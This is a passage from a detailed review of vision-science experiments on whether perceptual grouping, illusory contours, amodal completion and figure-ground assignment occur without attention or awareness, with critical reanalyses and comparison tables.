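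Contour integration appears to be more selective. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, covered in the same review, observers who were unaware of the contours integrated only conspicuous circles, and only when the main task was easy. Observers who were aware of them also integrated S-shaped curves. Results for illusory figures are mixed. In one study, people responded more slowly to a dashed line when notched discs unexpectedly formed an illusory rectangle over its gaps, even though they had not noticed the rectangle. In another, unnoticed illusory objects did not guide attention the way noticed ones did. Both studies had fewer than 30 participants, so the second may have lacked the statistical power to detect an effect.

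### Unattended, unseen or forgotten

Moore and Egeth concluded that grouping occurs without attention but that the patterns may not enter memory without it. A participant could therefore have consciously seen the railway tracks and forgotten them before being asked. Jeremy Wolfe called this possibility inattentional amnesia. If he is right, the experiments still show grouping without attention, but not without awareness.

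The objection is hard to test because people who know in advance that they should report anything unexpected start looking for it, and their inattentional blindness shrinks or disappears (Ward and Scholl, 2015). The method in *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* (Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) may get round this problem, because it made people miss things repeatedly even though it measured their awareness on every trial. A similar design for background patterns would give people much less time to forget anything they had seen.

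The background-change experiments leave the most time for forgetting, because the questions come only after a long block of trials (160 in Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld's version). A person might have glimpsed the columns on trial 30 and forgotten them by the end. But 13 of the 14 people shown connected shapes could report them, so people could remember a background shape under these conditions. Squares and crosses made of separate segments affected the central task at least as much, yet only three of 12 people could report them. Simple forgetting does not easily explain this difference. Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld suggest instead that connectedness may be critical for consciously perceiving an unattended shape.

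Connected shapes are also the clearest case of inattention without unawareness. They affected performance on a task that gave people no reason to attend to them, but nearly everyone knew they were there, so the result is not evidence for or against unconscious processing.

The awareness check for the squares and crosses of dots is inconclusive, because the analysis included all 12 participants and the three who reported the pattern could have contributed much of the effect. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues found that this practice is widespread in studies using the background-change method. Across their sample of 51 experiments, which also covered moving objects and words, studies that analysed everyone together had an average effect of r = 0.49 (a correlation, where 0 means no effect), compared with 0.24 for studies that first removed the people who had noticed. Other differences between the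 studies could account for part of the gap.

De Pontes Nobre and colleagues' overall average of 0.33 is probably too high as well. Small studies with weak or negative results appeared to be missing, and a statistical correction for this lowered the average to 0.18, still reliably above zero. Their own analysis therefore suggests publication bias, although they write in their discussion that they found none.

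The best evidence for grouping without awareness in this literature comes from two results. People who told Wood and Simons that they had noticed no pattern still showed the illusion, and columns and rows influenced a group of 14 people who could not report them. Even in the second group, people were unaware only of the arrangement. Thirteen of the 14 said they had seen something besides the central square, and 12 correctly named the colours of the dots.

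## Grouping of masked and suppressed elements into rows, contours and shapes

Masking and continuous flash suppression (CFS) can hide the elements themselves, not only their arrangement. Researchers can therefore run the harder test of whether elements still group when a person reports seeing nothing.

### Rows and columns under masking

In *Subliminal Gestalt grouping*, Montoro, Luna and Ortells (2014) used masked patterns as primes, with elements grouped into rows or columns by either proximity or similar lightness. People responded faster to a visible target when its direction matched that of the prime. The researchers measured awareness objectively by asking participants to identify the primes in a separate block and a different group of people to detect them. They report reliable priming for both cues with no awareness of the primes. But a separate block gives each person one overall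 score, so it cannot show whether a few primes became visible during the priming trials.

Ruth Kimchi, Dina Devyatko and Shahar Sabary instead asked participants about their awareness on every trial. In the masking experiments of *Can perceptual grouping unfold in the absence of awareness?*, a trial began with a small cross for one second, followed by the first mask, a square of random light and dark specks, for 100 milliseconds. The prime then appeared for 40 milliseconds. It was a six-by-six grid of circles, with dark and light circles in alternating columns or rows. A second mask covered it for 60 milliseconds, and then five clearly visible lines appeared, all vertical or all horizontal. Participants pressed one of two keys as fast as possible to report the direction of the lines, then rated how well they had seen the prime, from 0 ("I saw nothing") to 3 ("I clearly saw a pattern of circles").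 Another experiment used a four-by-four grid of circles, joined into columns or rows by short lines.

The 19 people who saw the grids of dark and light circles rated the prime 0 on 67 per cent of trials. On those trials they took 583 milliseconds to respond when the directions of prime and target matched and 602 when they did not, a priming effect of 19 milliseconds. The 20 people who saw the connected circles rated the prime 0 on 53 per cent of trials, and priming on those trials was 21 milliseconds. Priming was not reliably larger in either experiment when people rated the prime 2 or 3.

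These effects may not require much linking of separate elements. Driver's objection to the line illusions applies here too, since coarse vision could register the columns as blurred bars. The connected primes have a further problem, because their joining lines were vertical or horizontal, like the lines of the target, and might have speeded the response even if no column had formed.

### The same primes under flash suppression

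Kimchi and colleagues then hid the same primes with CFS. Each prime stayed on until the target appeared, 200 to 800 milliseconds later. People rated the prime 0 on 56 to 62 per cent of trials, much as they had under masking, but these unseen primes had no detectable effect. Averaged over both kinds of grouping, priming on trials rated 0 was 0.4 milliseconds under CFS and 20.6 under masking, a highly reliable difference. Primes that people saw under CFS still produced priming, of 19 milliseconds for similarity and 45 for connectedness.

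The evidence that the two methods differ is stronger than the evidence that CFS abolished priming. The data for the unseen CFS primes were only 2.7 times (similarity) and 3.2 times (connectedness) more likely if there was no priming than if there was some. The same group later required a ratio of at least 3 to count as evidence.

Short exposure cannot explain why the CFS primes failed, because they stayed on screen at least five times as long as the masked ones. Fading over the trial cannot explain it either, because the prime was still on screen when the target appeared.

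Kimchi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used the rating scale differently under the two methods. If they were more reluctant to report primes under masking, more of the masked trials rated 0 would have involved some awareness. The trials with no prime provide a rough check. Under masking, participants gave a rating above 0 on 47 per cent of trials with connected circles and 45 per cent of blank trials, a d′ of about 0.05. Under CFS the figures were 40 and 16 per cent, a d′ of about 0.76. For circles grouped by lightness, d′ was about 0.30 under masking and 0.45 under CFS. These values come from group averages, which tend to understate d′ when individuals use the scale differently, but they suggest that the masked primes were, if anything, harder to detect. Greater visibility is therefore unlikely to explain why the masked primes were effective.

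The remaining explanation is that masking and CFS disrupt different parts of visual processing. Brain-imaging studies suggest that CFS weakens activity in early visual areas and that little of it reaches higher ones. Kimchi and colleagues infer that grouping takes place in higher areas, or depends on feedback from them, and that masked primes are processed far enough to be grouped. Bruno Breitmeyer has ranked methods of hiding stimuli by how much unconscious processing they allow, with rivalry between the eyes at the bottom, but he calls the ranking tentative and warns that it does not correspond neatly to levels of the cortex. A simpler version of the same idea is that CFS leaves the signals from the circles too weak to be grouped anywhere in the visual system.

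Both versions are hard for recurrent processing theory (RPT) to explain. On Lamme's account, masking cuts recurrent processing short, yet the masked rows and columns were the ones that primed. Either the masks left enough recurrent processing for rows to form, or the feedforward sweep can register rows without it.

Priming can also miss features that the brain registers but does not use for the task. The connected circles could match the target in lightness as well as direction. A match in lightness had no effect under either method, even though the visual system needed the circles' contrast with the background to register them. This does not explain the difference between the methods, because direction was equally relevant to the task in both.

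### From rows to whole shapes

Grouping elements into rows or columns requires clustering at most, so Devyatko and colleagues tested shape formation with squares and diamonds made of four L-shaped corners. The timing and the rating scale were the same as in the masking experiments above. In one block, people judged whether the target was a square or a diamond. In another, the target was a cross or an X made of similar corners, so the prime could match its parts but not its overall shape. The targets were smaller than the primes so that matching lines did not fall on the same places on the retina.

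With masking, corners that people rated 0 sped up responses to a matching shape by 17 milliseconds, and a repeat with different targets found an effect of the same size. Corners alone did not prime responses. A square and a diamond differ in the tilt of their lines, but if tilt alone had caused the priming, it would have appeared in both blocks. Devyatko and colleagues propose that when the arms of neighbouring corners line up, the whole shape displaces its parts.

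The evidence is weaker for shapes made of four separate sides with no corners. When unseen, these sped up responses to a matching shape by 18 milliseconds, but they also sped up responses to matching parts by 21 milliseconds, so the tilt of the lines could explain both effects. An earlier study by Breitmeyer and colleagues found no unconscious priming from separate sides. The gaps in its shapes took up half of each side, compared with a quarter in the Haifa experiment.

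Sabary, Devyatko and Kimchi (2020) found a limit to grouping without awareness in *The role of visual awareness in processing of global structure*. The primes were a large diamond made of 12 small stars and a large square made of 12 small triangles. When 35 people rated the primes' visibility as 0, the stars and triangles primed responses to small stars and triangles by 20 milliseconds, but the large shape had no reliable effect. When people saw the primes, the large shape primed responses by 23 milliseconds, but its elements did not.

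The table compares the three Haifa studies. In all three, an unseen prime was one rated 0 and a seen prime was one rated 2 or 3.

| What the prime and target could share | Method | Priming when unseen | Priming when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows or columns, by lightness | Masking | 19 ms | 28 ms |
| | CFS | None | 19 ms |
| Rows or columns, by connectedness | Masking | 21 ms | 25 ms (just short of significance) |
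| | CFS | None | 45 ms |
| Square or diamond made of four corners | Masking | 17 ms | 54 ms |
| | Masking, different targets | 17 ms | 108 ms |
| | CFS | None | 86 ms |
| Square or diamond made of four separate sides | Masking | 18 ms | 100 ms |
| Large shape made of 12 small elements | Masking | None | 23 ms |
| The 12 small elements themselves | Masking | 20 ms | None |
| Large shape made of 4 big elements | Masking | None | None |
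| The 4 big elements themselves | Masking | 25 ms | 52 ms |

None of these studies included a forced choice about the prime, so all their evidence of unawareness is subjective. Some trials rated 0 may really have involved a visible prime. Suppose that truly unseen primes have no effect, and that a misrated prime has as much effect as one rated 2 or 3. The share of trials rated 0 that would have to be misrated is then:

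share misrated = priming when unseen ÷ priming when seen

For rows and columns this gives shares of 19 ÷ 28, or 68 per cent, and 21 ÷ 25, or 84 per cent. People are unlikely to have denied seeing a visible pattern that often. For the squares and diamonds the share is only 16 to 32 per cent. It would be higher if people had only glimpsed the misrated primes, since a glimpse probably primes less than a clear view. Even so, rating errors are a much bigger problem for the evidence for unconscious shape than for the evidence for unconscious clustering.

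### Does the larger shape need awareness?

Sabary and colleagues conclude that awareness can be essential for joining small elements into a large shape. They reconcile this with the results for corners by suggesting that some shapes are harder to form than others. The arms of neighbouring corners lie along the same edge, so the outline is easy to complete, whereas a ring of stars has no such edges. D. Samuel Schwarzkopf and Geraint Rees had also found no shape priming from small dots or striped patches hidden by rapid contrast reversals, once they prevented prime and target from overlapping on the retina.

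Sabary and colleagues doubt that the masks hid the large shape more thoroughly than the small stars and triangles. Masks work best when they resemble what they hide, they argue, and theirs were made of short lines, which are more like the small elements than the large shape. People also gave a rating of 0 about equally often when judging large shapes (53 per cent) and small elements (51 per cent).

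Persuh, Emmanouil and Ro have raised the more general worry that failures of unconscious processing may reflect too little visual input. Seen and unseen primes were both shown for 40 milliseconds, which was long enough for the large shape to prime when people saw it. But the brain's response to the same flash varies in strength from trial to trial. A stronger response could make a prime both easier to see and easier to group, in which case the grouping would accompany awareness without depending on it. The experiment cannot rule this out. The four-element patterns show that exposure does matter. Their large shape did not prime even when people saw it, and earlier experiments with unmasked patterns of this kind had found such priming only at exposures of 690 milliseconds.

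The limit also does not hold across laboratories. When participants in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues ignored the primes, the large shapes speeded matching responses by 9 and 6 milliseconds, while the small squares and diamonds did not speed them. This is the reverse of the Haifa result for unseen primes, although the analysis by Prieto and colleagues still favoured a conscious explanation for the effect of the large shapes. The tasks may explain the reversal. In the Haifa block that showed priming from small elements, people classified small elements in the target, whereas Prieto's participants always classified a square or diamond three to four degrees across. A hidden prime may have more influence at the scale people use to classify the target.

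### Contours

Li and Li (2015), in *Contour integration, attentional cuing, and conscious awareness*, tested contour integration in two ways. In the first, a field of small striped patches appeared for 50 milliseconds. Nine lay on a circle, with their stripes running along it (collinear), across it (orthogonal) or at 45 degrees to it. A tenth of a second later, a single patch flashed either where the circle had been or on the opposite side, and people judged which way it tilted. They also monitored a ring of coloured discs around the edge of the display and withheld their response if one was purple, which kept their attention away from the circles.

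After 600 trials, 18 of the 26 participants reported no shapes and rated their confidence in having seen each kind of circle at 3 or below on a five-point scale. These 18 still responded 19 milliseconds faster when the patch appeared where a collinear circle had been. Orthogonal circles had no reliable effect (−8 milliseconds). Once people knew about the circles, both kinds gave a reliable advantage, 25 milliseconds for collinear circles and 10 for orthogonal ones.

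Li and Li conclude that collinear contours can form without awareness but orthogonal ones cannot. They suggest that collinear contours rely on the base grouping described by Roelfsema, while orthogonal ones need activity to spread along an attended object. The data support the claim about collinear contours better than the claim about orthogonal ones. The change from unaware to aware did not differ reliably between the two kinds of contour. When people deliberately looked for the circles, they found the collinear ones 74 per cent of the time but the orthogonal ones only 55 per cent, with chance at 50. Orthogonal circles may have failed to attract attention simply because their grouping was weak.

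The collinear effect also does not show that the brain represented a circle unconsciously. In one model that Li and Li consider, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) excite one another when the lines they respond to most strongly are aligned, so a stretch of contour stands out from its surroundings. That would draw attention to the right place even if the brain never represented a closed shape. Participants also answered the questionnaire only after the whole block, so they may have noticed the circle and then forgotten it.

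The second test used CFS with another 18 people. Fields containing a collinear circle became visible 102 milliseconds sooner than random fields under CFS, and 43 milliseconds sooner in a control condition without suppression between the eyes. Orthogonal circles had no reliable advantage in either condition. The 59-millisecond difference suggests that alignment helps a pattern overcome suppression, but these times cannot show that the contour had formed before anything became visible.

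*Perceptual Organization Without Perception* reports that people can learn subliminally to integrate elements into a contour, even when the local details change randomly during training. They learned only when the contours were consistently paired with task-relevant targets.

Zhang and Ro (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Continuity During Visual Suppression*, used two methods to suppress awareness of briefly shown crosses. Each cross was made of a horizontal and a vertical set of parallel lines, and one set seemed to pass over the other because its central lines continued unbroken. One group of participants saw a mask after the cross, and another received a magnetic pulse over the early visual cortex. Participants who reported not seeing a cross still identified the continuous set more often than chance, and equally well with either method. The pulse adds no pattern to the display, so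 the result does not depend on a peculiarity of the mask. The result still relies on participants' own reports of what they saw, which are a subjective measure of awareness.

### Patterns that emerge from suppression sooner

Organised patterns often emerge from CFS first, which is puzzling if CFS prevents grouping. In *Gestalt formation promotes awareness of suppressed visual stimuli during binocular rivalry* (Nikiforova, Cowell and Huber, 2023), people stopped each trial as soon as they saw any part of the hidden image, then reported which parts they had seen. The images contained discs whose notches either faced each other, as in a Kanizsa figure, or did not. Facing discs emerged sooner, and people more often reported both members of a facing pair. In a display of four discs, people reported all four together more often than a model based on collinear pairs predicted, which Nikiforova and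 colleagues attribute to an illusory cross. However, people reported what they saw only after some of the image had become visible, so the discs may have grouped as they emerged.

Amir, Maoz and Mudrik (2026) expected ambiguous images to emerge into awareness sooner, but their results in *Mid-level perceptual features, and not ambiguity, accelerate access to awareness* pointed instead to symmetry, a grouping cue. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 50 people each, using partly covered dice faces. In the first, where a diagonal bar covered part of each face, a face that could have been a two, three, four or five emerged after 2.63 seconds on average, and one that could only be a two after 2.83. But control images with a dot where no die has one showed nearly the same difference, 2.64 against 2.79 seconds. The ambiguous images were also more symmetrical, because the bar ran through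 the centre. The second experiment matched symmetry between the dice and the controls, and both again showed the difference. In the third, an irregular covering removed the symmetry but kept the differences in ambiguity, and all the images took about the same time to emerge.

Amir and colleagues think symmetry is the most likely cause, but they proposed this after seeing the results and did not design the experiments to test it. The position of the bar could matter for some other reason. If symmetry is responsible, the visual system must have compared separate parts of the image, either during suppression or in the last moments before the image emerged. The method cannot determine which. A masked-priming study they cite suggests the later time, because it concluded that grouping by mirror symmetry requires awareness.

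## Illusory and occluded shapes whose parts are not seen

When people don't see the notched discs of a Kanizsa figure, an experiment may still show that the brain processed the discs, for instance by registering their positions and the directions of the notches. It may also show that the brain linked the discs by joining edges that line up across the gaps, or that it represented an illusory surface, with its own contours, in front of the discs. Many effects of hidden Kanizsa figures can be explained by processing or linking alone.

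### Kanizsa triangles under flash suppression

Wang, Weng and He (2012), in *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness*, measured how long a Kanizsa triangle took to emerge from continuous flash suppression (CFS). The triangle faded in over one second, and people pressed a key to show which side something had appeared on. For ten people, the triangle took 1.94 seconds on average to emerge, and the same discs set at random angles took 2.40 seconds, a difference of 466 milliseconds. Random angles also destroy the symmetry of the display, so another 12 people saw a comparison figure that stayed symmetrical because every disc was turned by 180 degrees. The triangle then emerged 629 milliseconds sooner than the comparison figure. Without suppression between the eyes, the two differences were only 77 and 175 milliseconds.

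Emergence times cannot show that anything happened before suppression began to fail. Even taken at face value, these results are evidence of linking at most, and Wang and colleagues state that the results are not direct evidence of illusory contours.

In *No evidence for surface organization in Kanizsa configurations during continuous flash suppression*, Moors, Wagemans and colleagues (2015) tried to separate linking from surface formation. They replaced the discs with crosses, whose arms line up across the gaps but produce no illusory surface. They also used curved elements, which produce a surface even though their edges do not line up. If the surface speeds emergence from suppression, the curved elements should emerge sooner than their rotated versions, but the crosses should not emerge sooner than theirs.

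In a group of 20 people, discs, crosses and curved elements all emerged sooner in the standard arrangement than when each element was turned by about 45 degrees. The data were 53 times more likely if this advantage was the same for all three than if it differed. In a second group of 20, the advantage was clear for discs and crosses but not for curved elements. Crosses showed the advantage in both groups, so the advantage does not require a surface.

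Moors and colleagues suspect that it may not require linking either. Their standard displays contained mostly horizontal and vertical edges, to which people are especially sensitive, and turning the elements by 45 degrees made those edges oblique. This cannot explain Wang's 180-degree comparison, because turning a disc halfway round does not change the tilt of its edges. The edges of neighbouring discs also stay on the same straight lines, but farther apart. The result of that experiment may therefore have depended on the distance between aligned edges, and sensitivity to that distance would be a form of linking.

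### Asking people whether they see the triangle

Harris, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2011) tested directly for the illusory shape in *Contextual Illusions Reveal the Limit of Unconscious Visual Processing*. One eye saw four notched discs for 200 milliseconds. Three of them formed a right-angled triangle that pointed left or right, and the fourth was a decoy. The other eye saw flashing patches that covered the discs but not the gaps that the triangle's sides would cross. Seven people judged which way the triangle pointed. They were right 97 per cent of the time without the patches and 51 per cent of the time with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

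A simpler illusion persisted under the same method. Ten people compared two identical grey circles on a hidden background that was dark on one side and light on the other. They chose the circle on the dark side as brighter on 74 per cent of trials, although they could not tell which side of the background was darker. This illusion depends on contrast at each circle's border, whereas the triangle depends on the relation between separate discs.

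Something other than people's unawareness of the discs may have made the triangle disappear. The bright patches may have obscured a faint illusory edge. CFS may also disrupt neurons that combine signals from the two eyes, and such neurons seem to contribute to illusory contours.

Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, addressed both doubts by showing the same images to both eyes and adding a real triangle slightly brighter than the background. In their first experiment, the discs appeared three times per trial, each time for 17 milliseconds after a 300-millisecond mask. Seventeen people judged the direction of the faint real triangle correctly on 71 per cent of trials, but the direction of the Kanizsa triangle on only 51 per cent. They also scored at chance when asked which of the two lower discs had a right-angled notch.

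The comparison shows that people could have seen a faint edge if one had formed. But the masks covered the discs and overlapped only the corners of the real triangle. Too little information about the discs may have survived to produce an illusory edge, whether or not people were aware of the discs.

The second experiment used a longer exposure of 500 milliseconds. To make the discs invisible, it used stripes that swapped light and dark so rapidly that observers saw plain grey. Five trained observers, including Schwarzkopf, judged whether a tiny dot lay to the left or right of the side of a square. An illusory edge makes this easier because it marks where the side is. When the discs were visible, observers could place the dot to within 0.08 degrees of visual angle if the notches formed a square, and 0.21 degrees if they faced outwards. When the discs were invisible, the figures were 0.20 and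 0.21 degrees, so arranging the notches as a square no longer helped.

This experiment is the more informative of the two because its task depends on the edge itself, and an edge that observers did not consciously see might still have helped them. But it tested just five observers, and the data for the invisible discs were only 2.5 times more likely if the illusory figure gave no benefit than if it gave some.

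### Priming by masked illusory figures

Evidence on the other side comes mostly from priming. Poscoliero, Marzi and Girelli (2013), in *Unconscious priming by illusory figures*, showed an illusory square or diamond and then a real one, which served as both mask and target. People identified the real shape more easily when it matched the illusory one. Poscoliero and colleagues attribute this to the "salient region", the rough area that the elements enclose, which the brain can register without forming sharp contours. Priming shrank when they changed the elements to make this region less salient. Some priming remained even without the region, perhaps because the corners of a square and a diamond, where the elements sit, are in different places.

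In *Global shape integration and illusory form perception in the absence of awareness* (Jimenez, Montoro and Luna, 2017), illusory figures produced priming when the mask began 53 milliseconds after the prime, but not when it began 27 milliseconds after it.

*Illusory Form Perception and Perceptual Grouping Operations* (Jimenez and Montoro, 2018) added the control needed to interpret such effects. It compared Kanizsa-like primes with primes made of the same elements, rotated so that they still grouped vertically or horizontally but produced no illusory form. Priming was reliable in both experiments, which had 35 and 36 participants. The match between prime and target accounted for 31 and 16 per cent of the variation left after other effects were removed (partial eta squared of 0.31 and 0.16). Priming did not differ reliably between illusory and merely grouped primes.

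Priming by a masked Kanizsa figure is therefore poor evidence for an illusory surface, since linked elements can produce it without one. The result is also poor evidence against a surface, because the task may not be sensitive to surfaces. The two kinds of prime did not differ reliably across delays of up to 227 milliseconds, even though many people could probably see the primes by then.

### A visible shape from unseen elements

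Most masking experiments provide little visual input. Persuh, Emmanouil and Ro (2016), in *Perceptual overloading reveals illusory contour perception without awareness of the inducers*, tried to overcome this by repeating the hidden image. Four notched elements appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond mask of randomly placed notched discs, and the cycle ran eight times. The elements stayed in the same places while the masks changed.

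Twelve people first judged whether the elements were present, with a d′ of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. They then judged whether the elements formed an illusory square or a diamond, and were right 69.7 per cent of the time, a d′ of 1.45. The average score was 0.8 standard deviations above chance, a large effect, but scores varied widely between people. The analysis included everyone, so selecting people who only seemed unaware cannot explain the result.

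The order of the tasks is a weakness. The illusory square appears only when the elements are present, so anyone who saw it during the detection task could have answered correctly. People may have ignored a faint square because they were looking for the elements. Or they may have seen neither the square nor the elements until they learned what to look for in the later task, in which case the detection score is weak evidence about their awareness during the later task.

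A second experiment reduces this worry because people rated their awareness of the elements on every trial. They gave a rating above "no experience" on 10.4 per cent of trials with the elements and 11.4 per cent of trials without them. On trials rated "no experience", the 11 people in the analysis still identified the shape 64 per cent of the time, again a large effect (0.9 standard deviations).

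Another 12 people saw the elements facing either inwards or outwards. They identified 82 per cent of shapes with inward-facing elements and 52 per cent with outward-facing ones. This is a strong control because the elements of a square and a diamond are in different places whichever way they face, so people using glimpses of the elements should have succeeded with both kinds. Some participants described faint contours and a slightly brighter area, but only when the elements faced inwards.

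These results show that the parts are linked and that a surface is probably formed, although a coarse impression of the enclosed area would be enough to tell a square from a diamond. Banica and Schwarzkopf recount that Gellatly made a similar claim in 1980, reporting a "ghostly triangle" from masked discs, but later experiments found that people became aware of the discs before the triangle.

### Why the results differ

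| Study | Method of hiding the elements | Judgement | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CFS | Where something appeared | Possible linking, but perhaps only as the discs emerged |
| Moors and colleagues | CFS | Position of the figure | Processing of edges; no sign of a surface |
| Harris and colleagues | CFS over the discs only | Direction of triangle | No visible surface |
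| Banica and Schwarzkopf | Three brief exposures with masks | Direction of triangle | No visible surface |
| | Rapid contrast reversal | Position of a dot | No sign of a contour, seen or unseen |
| Poscoliero and colleagues | Masking | Square or diamond | Processing and probably coarse linking |
| Jimenez and Montoro | Masking | Vertical or horizontal | Linking; no added effect of a surface |
| Persuh and colleagues | Repeated exposures with masks | Square or diamond | Linking and probably a visible surface |

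Kimchi and colleagues suggest that the mixed findings on Kanizsa figures reflect different methods of suppression. The tests also differ in what they can detect. A masked figure can prime a response if its parts are linked, even without an illusory contour, so the priming results are compatible with the failures to find a contour.

Persuh's experiments conflict directly with Banica and Schwarzkopf's first one, because both used masks seen by both eyes and asked people to judge the illusory shape. The difference in awareness criteria does not explain the conflict. Persuh's participants could not tell whether the elements were there. Banica and Schwarzkopf asked a harder question, about a detail of the discs, which people could get wrong while still glimpsing the discs. Their participants may therefore have been more aware of the discs than Persuh's were of the elements, yet they did not see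 the triangle.

The number of repetitions cannot be the whole explanation either. Persuh's participants did better with more cycles, but they were already above chance after two, with a total exposure of 40 milliseconds compared with 50 in Banica and Schwarzkopf's experiment. But Persuh's exposures were only 100 milliseconds apart, while Banica and Schwarzkopf's were more than 300 apart, and the longer gap leaves less chance for weak signals to add up.

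The shapes were also unequal. In Persuh's squares, the elements supplied 0.8 degrees of each 1.1-degree side, or 73 per cent. Banica and Schwarzkopf told people to judge the long side of a triangle whose discs were 4.3 degrees apart across and down. The discs supplied about 2.2 degrees of that side:

2.2 ÷ (4.3 × √2) = 0.36, or 36 per cent

Illusory edges are generally weaker when a smaller share of them is physically present. Closer exposures and shorter gaps could therefore explain why one group saw the shape and the other did not, even if both were equally aware of the elements. Using the dot task with Persuh's displays would be a good test, because it would show whether people had a contour to guide them or only a rough impression of the shape.

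Even if Persuh and colleagues are right, people consciously saw the illusory shape, so the result would show only that unseen parts contributed to a seen whole. None of the experiments here, including theirs, shows that the brain can represent an illusory surface that the person does not see.

### Shapes partly hidden behind other shapes

When a cup hides part of a plate, people see a whole plate rather than one with a piece missing. Psychologists call this amodal completion because, unlike a Kanizsa triangle, the completed part has no visible edge or brightness of its own. Local completion continues the visible edges smoothly behind the cover, while global completion favours the most symmetrical shape.

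Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2023), in *Perceptual organization and visual awareness*, used primes for which the two kinds of completion give different shapes. One prime was a disc with a round bite in its upper left and a square covering its upper right. Continuing the circle gives a disc with one bite, but symmetry implies a second bite behind the square. The visible target had one of these two complete shapes, and people reported which. If they had completed the prime, they should respond better to a matching target after that prime than after a neutral prime of two small squares.

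Colour-opponent flicker hid each prime for 300 milliseconds, longer than the 75 to 250 milliseconds that completion usually takes. Each of the four experiments tested 27 people with invisible primes and 18 with visible ones. Those shown invisible primes later had to choose between the two shapes and scored at chance, between 49.7 and 51.9 per cent.

The table gives the priming effects, calculated from the group averages as the reduction in response time divided by the proportion of correct answers. A negative number means people did worse after the covered shape.

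| Covered shape | Local, unseen | Global, unseen | Local, seen | Global, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with four bulges | 11 ms | 2 ms | 18 ms | 15 ms |
| Disc with two bites | 12 ms | −4 ms | 18 ms | −10 ms |
| Five-pointed star | −7 ms | −3 ms | 21 ms | 11 ms |
| Octagon | −3 ms | 0 ms | −6 ms | 15 ms |

Among the unseen primes, only the bitten disc produced a reliable effect, which was for local completion at 12 milliseconds. The effect was modest (0.375 standard deviations, one-sided p = 0.031). Kimchi and colleagues conclude that local completion can happen without awareness, but apparently only when the prime, if visible, produces no competing global completion. They argue that discs with bulges and stars, which produced both completions when seen, produced neither when unseen.

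The evidence for the role of competition is weak. The unseen disc with bulges had a local effect almost as large as the bitten disc's, and the statistical analysis of that effect was inconclusive. The star is better evidence, since its data were about 12 times more likely if there was no local priming than if there was.

Global completion was more consistently absent when the primes were unseen. The octagon is the best test because, when seen, it produced only global completion. When it was unseen, the data were about five times more likely if there was no global priming than if there was. The unseen star also showed no global effect, even though its complete shape is familiar. Kimchi and colleagues suggest that good continuation relies on early visual areas, while symmetry produces strong responses only in higher ones. Flicker may have left enough signal for the early areas to continue an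 edge but too little for the higher areas to detect the symmetry. They call for tests that hide the primes in other ways.

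## Figure-ground assignment and unconscious access to object memory

In Rubin's picture of a vase and two faces, either region could be the object until the visual system assigns the border between them to one side. Symmetry favours the vase. *The Role of Knowledge in Figure-Ground Assignment*, an essay for the textbook *Sensation & Perception*, gives Mary Peterson's explanation that the faces can compete because the border looks like a face. The side that loses the border looks shapeless near it.

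Many computational models treat figure assignment as a competition in which units responding to one side of a border inhibit units responding to the other. Familiarity can give a region an advantage, as convexity and symmetry do. Peterson and Gibson showed this in 1994 with displays in which one side of a central border depicted a familiar object. Cacciamani, Mojica and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *Semantic access occurs outside of awareness for the ground side*. When both sides were symmetrical, people saw the familiar side as the figure on 77 per cent of trials if the display was upright and 66 per cent if it was upside down. When only the unfamiliar side was symmetrical, the rates were 48 and 38 per cent. Turning a display upside down makes the object harder to recognise but doesn't change its convexity, area or symmetry, so familiarity accounts for the difference of about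 ten percentage points.

### Figures in an unattended background

Kimchi and Peterson (2008), in *Figure-Ground Segmentation Can Occur Without Attention*, adapted the background-change method to figure-ground assignment. The background was a row of eight regions of equal colour, alternately convex and concave. People who attend to such a row see the convex regions as shapes and the concave ones as gaps between them. The 46 participants had to compare a chequered square that lay on the fifth region. The outlines of the regions always changed between displays, but the fifth region switched between figure and ground on only half the trials.

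To combine speed and accuracy, Kimchi and Peterson divided response time by the proportion of correct answers, so lower scores are better. When the square stayed the same, people scored about 23 milliseconds better if the fifth region kept its status. When the square changed, they scored about 29 milliseconds better if the region's status changed too.

The visual system might have registered the change in convexity without assigning any figures. Kimchi and Peterson argue against this because the direction of the change mattered. Scores averaged 681 milliseconds when the region changed from ground to figure and 649 milliseconds when it changed from figure to ground. A new figure under the square should be distracting, whereas the change in curvature is equally large in both directions. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a bulging outline might be more distracting when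 it appears than when it disappears, whether or not people see it as a figure.

Immediately after the last trial, participants answered surprise questions about whether the square had just been on a shape or on a space between shapes, and whether that had changed during the trial. Only 46 per cent answered the first correctly and 50 per cent the second, no better than guessing. Another 23 people, who attended to the background and answered the same questions after every trial, were right 96 and 93 per cent of the time. The surprise questions came just after the display vanished, so participants had less time to forget it than they would with a questionnaire about a whole block. But each of the 46 participants answered each question only once, so the estimates are imprecise. A true success rate as high as 64 per cent on the question about change would still be compatible with the result.

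The square also lay on the region whose figure-ground status mattered. The regions were about 2.3 degrees wide on average, which put their borders less than a degree from the square, so some attention may have spread to them. Kimchi and Peterson claim only that figure-ground assignment can occur without focal attention, and the data support that claim.

Only convexity distinguished the regions. Kimchi and Peterson suggest that assignment may require attention when cues are weaker or conflict, as they often do in natural scenes. This would help reconcile their result with Kimchi and Razpurker-Apfeld's finding that unattended dots had no effect when people had to separate a shape from surrounding dots by colour.

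### Familiar objects on the losing side

Peterson and Gibson's results are hard to reconcile with the traditional view that vision first finds the figure and only then compares it with memory, because on that view familiarity could not influence the choice of figure. However, the brain might have recognised the familiar object only on trials where people saw its side as the figure. To find out whether the brain also recognises objects on the side seen as ground, Peterson and her colleagues designed silhouettes that people almost always see the same way.

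Each silhouette is a small, enclosed, symmetrical black shape that resembles nothing in particular. Its left and right borders also trace parts of a familiar object, such as a butterfly or a boot, on the white side. Because small size, enclosure and symmetry strongly favour the black region as the figure, people see the black shape on a white background and rarely notice the object outside it.

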